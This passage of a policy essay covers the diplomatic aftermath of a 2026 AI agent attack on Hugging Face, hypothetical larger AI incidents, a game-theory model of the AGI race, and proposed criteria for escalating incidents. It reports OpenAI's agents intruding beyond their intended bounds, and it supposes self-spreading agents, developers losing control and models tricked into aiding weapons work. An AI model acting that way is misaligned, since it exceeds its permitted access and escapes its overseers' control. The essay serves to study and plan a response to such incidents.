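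These explanations overlap. OpenAI had called the intrusion a warning shot, so some of the companies' alarm probably came from what their agents had done. But Amodei's main arguments to the Council were about biological weapons and losing control of future models, and he could have made them without the events of July. The companies' warnings reached prime ministers directly. Without those warnings, an attack with so little known damage probably would not have led 20 governments to agree on the same text within ten weeks.

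Delangue, the only speaker whose company had been attacked, wanted better disclosure but warned the Council against "fear-based narratives" and science-fiction imagery. He thought the greater risk was a few companies and countries holding most of the power, and he defended open models as a remedy. Ministers could therefore hear one lesson of the July attack from Delangue and a different one from Amodei, whose company makes competing models.

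As another measure of the change in mood, Gill said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week, compared with three in 2017. That comparison covers too long a period to test the effect of one summer, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2017. A comparison with 2025 would be more useful, but he did not give that year's figure in the reported remarks.

The incidents seem to have affected the details of the diplomacy more than whether it happened. They gave Delangue a seat at the Security Council and gave the appeal its one concrete sentence. They may also be why the American and Chinese talks came to include a channel for incidents as well as an exchange of views. In New York shortly before the summit, economic officials from both countries discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting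 channel*. Both countries knew about the July attack by then.

### Five months on, beside the earlier shocks

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July 2026, so by early December almost five months had passed. The table compares the AI case with earlier shocks after about the same amount of time.

| Shock | What governments had done after about five months |
|---|---|
| Oil embargo, October 1973 | Thirteen importers had met in Washington, and all but France had agreed to work on a joint plan |
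| Herstatt Bank, June 1974 | Central-bank governors had met; they set up the Basel Committee about a month later |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | No joint measure; the formal American accusation was still two months away |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | They had adopted two treaties |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | The World Health Assembly had asked the WHO to look for the virus's source |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Two voluntary declarations and an incident channel that was still being set up in November |

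On this measure, the AI response was further along than the response to WannaCry, which did much more damage, and roughly level with the oil importers' response in March 1974. But the importers had already begun work on a plan that became a treaty eight months later, while no drafting group for an AI treaty is known to have met by December 2026. The IAEA's board asked for drafts 25 days after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, whereas the September signatories asked UN members only to "explore" an institution.

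The weaker response in 2026 does not prove that AI is a harder subject for diplomacy than nuclear power, because the harm was much smaller and governments had less to build on. Chernobyl's negotiators started with an established agency, existing guidelines and fallout in their own countries. The governments of 2026 had a scientific panel without powers, a set of voluntary principles and a list of break-ins in which hardly anyone abroad had lost anything.

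The next step may depend on existing institutions such as the G20. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Miliband has promised to put AI at the centre of it. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so British officials could ask them to extend their incident channel to the other members. That would be a much smaller request than asking for an agency modelled on the IAEA, and Trump could accept it more easily because every government would remain in charge of its own companies.

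## Larger AI incidents that have not happened

The AI incidents of 2026 did so little damage abroad that the modest diplomacy after them is a poor guide to how governments would respond to a disaster. Four hypothetical incidents could each do far more harm than the real cases so far. An AI agent could spread through computers in many countries without anyone knowing who launched it. A terrorist could make a pathogen with AI help. A market or a power grid could fail, partly because of AI. An AI system could make an error during a clash between two armed forces. In each case, somebody would have a motive to dispute the cause.

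### An agent with no known operator

In one hypothetical incident, security staff in thirty countries find the same intruder on their networks within a week. The intruder is an AI agent that breaks into a computer, installs its tools, steals login details and uses them to reach the next machine. It runs on an open-weight model, so no provider has a log of its instructions.

Large models need more computing power than most office computers have, so the infected machines would probably hold only a small program controlled by a few powerful servers. If investigators found those servers, they could compare the model's files with published ones and might identify the model within hours. They might also find the agent's working notes, including the first instruction somebody gave it. The company renting out the servers might know who paid for them, unless the agent had broken into the servers too.

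Victims, hosting companies and national cyber agencies would each hold part of this evidence. Together they would probably identify the model's developer long before they found the person who launched the agent, so many people might blame the developer's country. If a Chinese laboratory had published the model, American politicians might speak of a Chinese attack. The Chinese government would have good reason to object, since anyone could have downloaded the files. A government that was responsible could lie about the cause, calling a deliberate attack a runaway accident or blaming foreign hackers for an experiment that its own researchers had lost control of.

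Governments could start cooperating before they knew who controlled the agent. Every affected country would want a list of infected machines and a way to clean them, and sharing both would take little effort. WannaCry led to no treaty, but the United States and its allies had a hostile state to blame for it. An incident caused by an agent that no state controlled would be more like Chernobyl, which nobody wanted repeated. But governments could not be sure that no state controlled the agent until they had found its operator.

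### A pathogen made with AI help

If a new disease spread, scientists might find signs that somebody had engineered the virus. Its genome would not show whether the maker had used a chatbot or a textbook to learn how to grow it. The evidence of AI's role would be in the maker's conversations with a model.

A company that hosts the model might have those conversations, but companies delete many records after a fixed period and keep the ones flagged by their safety filters for the longest time. If the filters missed the danger, the company might not have kept the record. A careful attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts, or use an open-weight model and leave no trace outside his own computer, so proof would probably depend on the police catching him.

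*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One test case was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison made from castor beans. The authorities stopped the plot, the accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI had helped. The first criterion is whether AI was a cause, so under the rules the case needed no international response. But the rules call for immediate escalation when a model has helped somebody make a biological weapon. Foreign governments could therefore hear at once about a plot that an AI company notices, but might never hear about a similar plot that the police uncover first.

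The government of the country where people first fell ill might rather blame a terrorist who used a foreign AI model than an accident in its own laboratories. The AI company's home government would prefer the opposite. The dispute over COVID-19's origin has involved only two main explanations, and terrorist use of AI would add a third.

Doctors and health ministries could still share samples and treatments without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Rules for AI models would be harder to agree on, because a government that denied the chatbot's role would see no reason for them.

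### A failure with several causes

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a paper on the race for advanced AI, gives two hypothetical examples of larger AI incidents. In one, a trading agent whose only instruction is to maximise returns sets off a worldwide sell-off. In the other, a program that balances the load on a power grid cuts power to hospitals.

Exchanges put a time on every order and grid operators log every command, so investigators could reconstruct what happened in both cases. They would find it much harder to say how much of it was due to AI. Suppose that a blackout needed all three of a heatwave, a power line closed for repairs and an AI program that moved too much load to another line. The AI supplier could truthfully say that the blackout would not have happened without the closed line, and the grid company could say the same of the program.

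Questions about the cause of a market crash can take years to answer. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators reported that September that one large automated sale had set off the fall. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader who worked from London with contributing to it.

Contracts can make the cause of an AI incident harder to establish. In December 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, brought together 36 experts from 12 countries to discuss serious AI incidents. Its account of the discussion, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, explains that a model's developers know how it behaves, while the businesses that use it see what it does in practice. Confidentiality clauses often stop them from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly say that the fault lay elsewhere.

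A government that had neglected its power lines would have reason to blame a foreign AI supplier, whose own government would have reason to blame the lines. Such disputes may matter least after a financial crash involving AI trading agents. After the 2008 crash, governments agreed on stricter bank rules without agreeing on who was at fault. Financial regulators already meet regularly, and they could require tests and automatic cut-offs for trading agents however much of the blame AI deserved. Those rules might help little with AI outside finance.

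### An error in a military clash

Suppose two navies are shadowing each other when an AI system on one ship classifies an approaching aircraft as a threat. An officer with seconds to decide accepts the classification and fires. The aircraft turns out to have been on a routine patrol.

Everyone would know within minutes which ship had fired. The evidence of why it fired would be in the ship's sensor data, the system's records and the officer's account, which one navy would hold and probably keep secret. The other side would have wreckage and its own radar tracks, which could show where the aircraft was flying but not how the AI system had interpreted it.

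In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The United States said the crew had mistaken it for a fighter, and Iran said the attack was deliberate. If an AI system were involved in such an attack, the side that fired could also blame an AI error. The other side would suspect an excuse, because an error is less threatening than an order to attack. The side that fired might also want to hide a real AI error, since admitting it would reveal a weakness in its weapons. If its leaders had promised that humans would always be involved in such decisions, as Trump and Xi reportedly did in November, an admission could look like a broken promise.

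Rules for civilian incidents would not help here. Gomez and colleagues don't propose a military exemption but defer to the exemptions in existing law, so a test case about the Israeli army's reported use of AI to select targets was excluded at the second step.

The answers to the five questions below are judgements about invented events, and real ones could turn out differently.

| Question | Agent with no known operator | Pathogen made with AI help | Market or grid failure | Military error |
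|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon outsiders would know the source, and when those concerned would admit it | The model within days; the operator perhaps never | The place of the first known cases within weeks; AI's part only after an arrest | The place within hours; AI's share after months, with companies contesting it | The ship within minutes; the reason perhaps never |
| Where harm would land | Many countries | Possibly every country | Connected grids or markets | The two sides, and civilians nearby |
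| Whom people would blame | The model's developer or a suspected state | A terrorist, a laboratory or an AI company | Operators, suppliers and regulators | The force that fired |
| What already exists | National response teams and the US–China incident channel | The WHO and a ban on biological weapons that has no inspectors | Regular meetings of financial regulators | Direct lines between some armed forces |
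| What governments might build soonest | A shared procedure for alerts and repairs | Checks on orders for synthetic genes | Tests and automatic cut-offs | A procedure between the two sides |

### Would a disaster wake governments up?

People who worry about the long-term dangers of AI often hope for a warning shot, and some of them have listed what would make one effective. It would have to be sudden, shocking and surprising. The public would have to see AI as the cause and turn against further AI development. Someone would also need to have a policy ready.

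All four incidents have weaknesses by this standard. The pathogen would shock people most, but investigators might never trace it to AI, and governments might respond by buying more AI for medical research. Cyberattacks are so common that the public might treat a runaway agent as just another attack. A demonstration of what AI can do in battle might persuade ministers to spend more on it.

The list suits people who want to stop AI development, but governments that only want a treaty on warnings don't need everything on it. The 1986 conventions did not depend on hostility to nuclear power, which most delegations wanted to keep. The oil embargo led to a treaty even though Saudi officials had warned of it.

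Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make a gloomier forecast in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that such a system would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to stop it, so any disaster that did leave time would come from a weaker system. Governments could easily learn the wrong lesson from that disaster. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed germ, for example, AI companies might say that the danger was bad users and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say that a cleverer model would have noticed the trick.

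Their precedent is COVID-19. Scientists could not rule out a laboratory accident, yet as of August 2025 there had been little or no worldwide coordination on the small amount of research that makes viruses more dangerous. The example is good evidence that a huge shock need not bring a ban, even one that would affect little research. It is weaker evidence that governments learn nothing, because the pandemic treaty they adopted that year covers laboratory safety.

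The summer of 2026 supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. As they had expected, people drew different lessons from the Hugging Face attack. The UN's scientific panel worried about how companies train agents, its critics about careless companies, and Hugging Face's chief executive about power in too few hands. But the attack also helped bring 20 governments to sign an appeal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had described the response to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug.

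Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how a badly understood shock can still produce drastic action. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks to do so, although Iraq had little to do with them. Politicians who had prepared a ban on superintelligence might use a minor AI disaster in the same way. This could work inside one country, but foreign governments are hard to persuade when the remedy does not match the event, and the invasion of Iraq split the United States from France and Germany.

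Other people think no catastrophe is necessary. Public concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and job losses may add to it. Leaders who come to see AI as a threat to their own lives may act as urgently as they would against a hostile power. Governments have acted after a near miss before. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 killed very few people, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their capitals eight months later and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, so the two countries could build on earlier negotiations.

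Both leaders had come close to a nuclear war, however, and each could destroy the other's country. A search for skin medicine prices in an Australian database does not cause comparable fear. Fear can also push governments apart. A president who sees a rival's AI as a weapon may decide to build a better one, just as the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

The remaining argument is that relying on warning shots is a mistake, partly on moral grounds, since hoping for a useful disaster means hoping that people will be hurt. Warning shots may also fail to prompt action. Anyone who wants to ignore a near miss can say that nothing terrible happened and that the company has fixed the fault. After a real disaster, the first explanation in the news may be a power cut or a bad software update, and many people will have stopped following the story before investigators mention AI.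 Miotti's (2026) Time article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

The historical cases support preparing early. The 1986 negotiators had guidelines to work from, and central bankers were already meeting in Basel before Herstatt failed. Writing the guidelines did not require agreement that a disaster was coming. The case for an immediate ban is separate and depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

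### A race in which the cost of disaster cancels out

Tan goes further than any of these critics, arguing that even a disaster everyone understood correctly might not slow the race. His paper models two rivals, such as the United States and China, that are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI able to do all human cognitive tasks. The leader is the one that deploys first. Four quantities decide what each side can expect:

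- I is what the leader spends.
- V is the value of the prize. In the simplest version the leader gets all of it.
- π is the probability that the system is safe.
- D is what a disaster would cost each side, whichever of them caused it.

The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Both include the same expected loss from disaster, so the advantage of leading is πV − I, and a side prefers to lead if this is positive.

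Suppose that the prize V is worth 30, the leader's spending I is 10, the probability of safety is 80 percent and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. The leader expects to gain 24 from the prize, lose 20 from disasters and spend 10, for a net payoff of −6. The follower's expected payoff is −20. Now suppose that a terrible accident persuades both governments that they would each lose 200 in a disaster.

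| Expected payoff | Disaster costs each side 100 | Disaster costs each side 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | −6 | −26 |
| Following | −20 | −40 |
| Advantage of leading | 14 | 14 |
| Neither side deploys | 0 | 0 |

Both sides are much worse off after the accident, but each still gains 14 by going first. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which a side would deploy even though it expected to lose by doing so. The bottom is I/π, or 12.5 in this example. The top, where the leader would break even, is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which rises from 37.5 to 62.5 when D doubles. The accident therefore doubles the width of the region.

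The effect is worse if each side trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each thinks its own system would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with only 75 percent. Leading then also avoids an extra 5 percent risk of disaster, which is worth 5 when D is 100 and 10 when D is 200. As D rises from 100 to 200, the advantage of leading rises from 19 to 24, so the accident speeds up the race.

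Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that does not launch a first strike can hope to avoid the war altogether, so the more terrible the war would be, the more cautious the government becomes. In the AI race he describes, waiting gives no protection, because the rival will deploy anyway.

Tan thinks a warning shot could work only if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could, for instance, make the leader alone pay a penalty if its system proved unsafe. In the example, a penalty above 70 would remove the advantage of leading, since a 20 percent chance of paying 70 is an expected loss of 14. Tan's full rule sets the penalty at 2D, so that the leader takes account of the damage to both sides. He accepts that nobody could put up a deposit as large as the cost of a global disaster. Governments could also promise the follower a share of the prize. With a 30 percent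 share, the follower would expect −12.8 and the leader −13.2, and neither would want to go first.

### What the model leaves out

The exception covers much of what diplomats would try to do after a disaster. Tan shows that a higher D does not make a side hold back by itself, not that governments would fail to agree.

By his own numbers, the two sides have a better reason to agree after the accident. His result does not use the bottom row of the table, because leading and following both assume that somebody deploys. But a side that was certain its rival would wait would get −6 from deploying and 0 from waiting, so it would wait too. Throughout the suicide region, then, both sides would keep an agreement to wait if each could check on the other.

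The accident also makes such an agreement easier to keep. With a prize of 40, a government that broke the agreement would expect to gain 2 if the harm from a disaster were 100, but to lose 18 if it were 200. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, which Tan discusses, both sides can likewise settle on restraint once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas in his the rival is already accelerating. But governments can negotiate during a race, as the Americans and Soviets did in 1963.

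Monitoring is the hard part. Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would let the side in front slow down while its rival was far behind. But he warns that it could have the opposite effect near the end of the race, because a government that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

An accident could change governments' estimate of π, the probability that anyone can build a safe system, as well as D. If agents escaped from several laboratories and that estimate fell from 80 to 30 percent, the expected prize in the example would be only 9, less than the 10 it costs to deploy, and leading would no longer be worthwhile. This effect is weak when the prize is very large. If the prize were worth a hundred times its spending, a government would continue unless it put π below 1 percent.

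Two other assumptions matter as much. The first is that the winner takes everything, although AI companies have so far sold rival products side by side. The second is that a disaster hurts both sides equally, which would be true of human extinction but of few smaller accidents. If the follower suffered only half as much as the leader, leading would be better by 4 when the harm to the leader was 100 but worse by 6 when it was 200, so the accident would act as a deterrent.

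In Tan's model, harm falls equally on everyone, which Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House think helps cooperation. Both can be right, because governments that face equal harm have no reason to hold back alone but do have a reason to want a rule that covers them all.

### Criteria for warning other governments

If proof of the cause might take months, governments could decide beforehand what evidence is enough for a warning. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which officials would apply in order:

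1. Was AI a cause, and with what confidence?
2. Does existing law exclude the case, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a model's files, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others, so that officials should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a five-point scale?
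6. Does containing it need several countries?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a narrowly avoided accident reveal a fault that others may share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the case calls for escalation, meaning a call for international coordination, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Severe harm that has spread across borders also calls for escalation. Lesser cases may lead to an alert, so that governments can share information, or to no international response.

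The third criterion follows a public health rule that requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Existing AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. SB 53, California's law on advanced models, counts the theft of a model's files as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer might know about the theft at once but never learn what the thieves did. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026), a summary of the proposal, recommends working out in advance who can see each stage of an incident.

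Gomez and colleagues left intent out of the criteria, partly because officials can rarely establish it in the first days. Health officials also don't have to know whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate before they report it. Leaving intent out would help most with an AI agent that has no known operator, because governments could warn one another about it while still arguing about who launched it, as the 1986 convention allows for reactors.

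In 2026, many of the cases involving OpenAI's agents looked minor on their own. EU rules require financial firms to add together computer failures that have the same root cause. Under a similar rule for AI, governments would have seen one large problem in OpenAI's training and testing instead of many small ones.

The researchers tried their criteria on ten cases. The result was escalation in five, including the Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, an alert in two and no international response in three. The evidence is thin so far, because the researchers also chose and judged the cases. They found that the criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's part was identifiable, but governments would find those easiest to recognise anyway.

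The four hypothetical incidents would be harder to judge. Officials would have to decide whether a developer can "lose control" of an open-weight model after giving up control by publishing it. The pathogen might fail the first test for months, as the ricin plot did. Whether a grid failure qualified would depend on how much AI had contributed, and a military error would not qualify at all.

### Shared definitions and near misses

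Governments would also have to mean the same thing by an AI incident. Experts convened by The Future Society identified three disagreements over the definition. Some definitions cover only proven damage, while others include near misses and hazards. Some cover malfunctions but not the deliberate misuse of a system that worked as designed. Some cover only single events, while others include slow changes such as job losses. A foiled attempt to make a pathogen with AI help would count as an incident under the widest definitions, but a definition limited to proven damage or to malfunctions could exclude it.

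The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers a partial solution. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets each country adapt them to its own laws. Australian and Kenyan officials could then at least compare reports, even if their governments disagreed about which incidents companies had to report.

Near misses are the best chance to learn about a danger before it does serious harm. Aviation investigators examine them under an international standard meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In AI, often only the developer knows that a near miss occurred. The experts in London thought that punishment discourages disclosure and that purely voluntary reporting misses serious cases. Their compromise is to require companies to report severe incidents and to give them a voluntary channel for near misses.

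They also suggest an intermediary that would remove companies' names before passing reports on, which would probably lead companies to share more. But an anonymous report would do little to help a government find out whose agent was in its computers, so the channel for learning from near misses could not also be used to warn victims.

Rehearsals would show which of these arrangements work. Aviation and nuclear operators must practise for emergencies, but many organisations that use AI have never tested their plans, according to The Future Society. Gomez and colleagues used the method of a crisis exercise for their ten cases, asking at each point what officials would have known, and they recommend repeating it with a wider range of participants. A useful exercise for the incidents above would put officials from two rival governments in separate rooms, give each side only the evidence it would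 have in a real incident, and measure how long they took to call each other.
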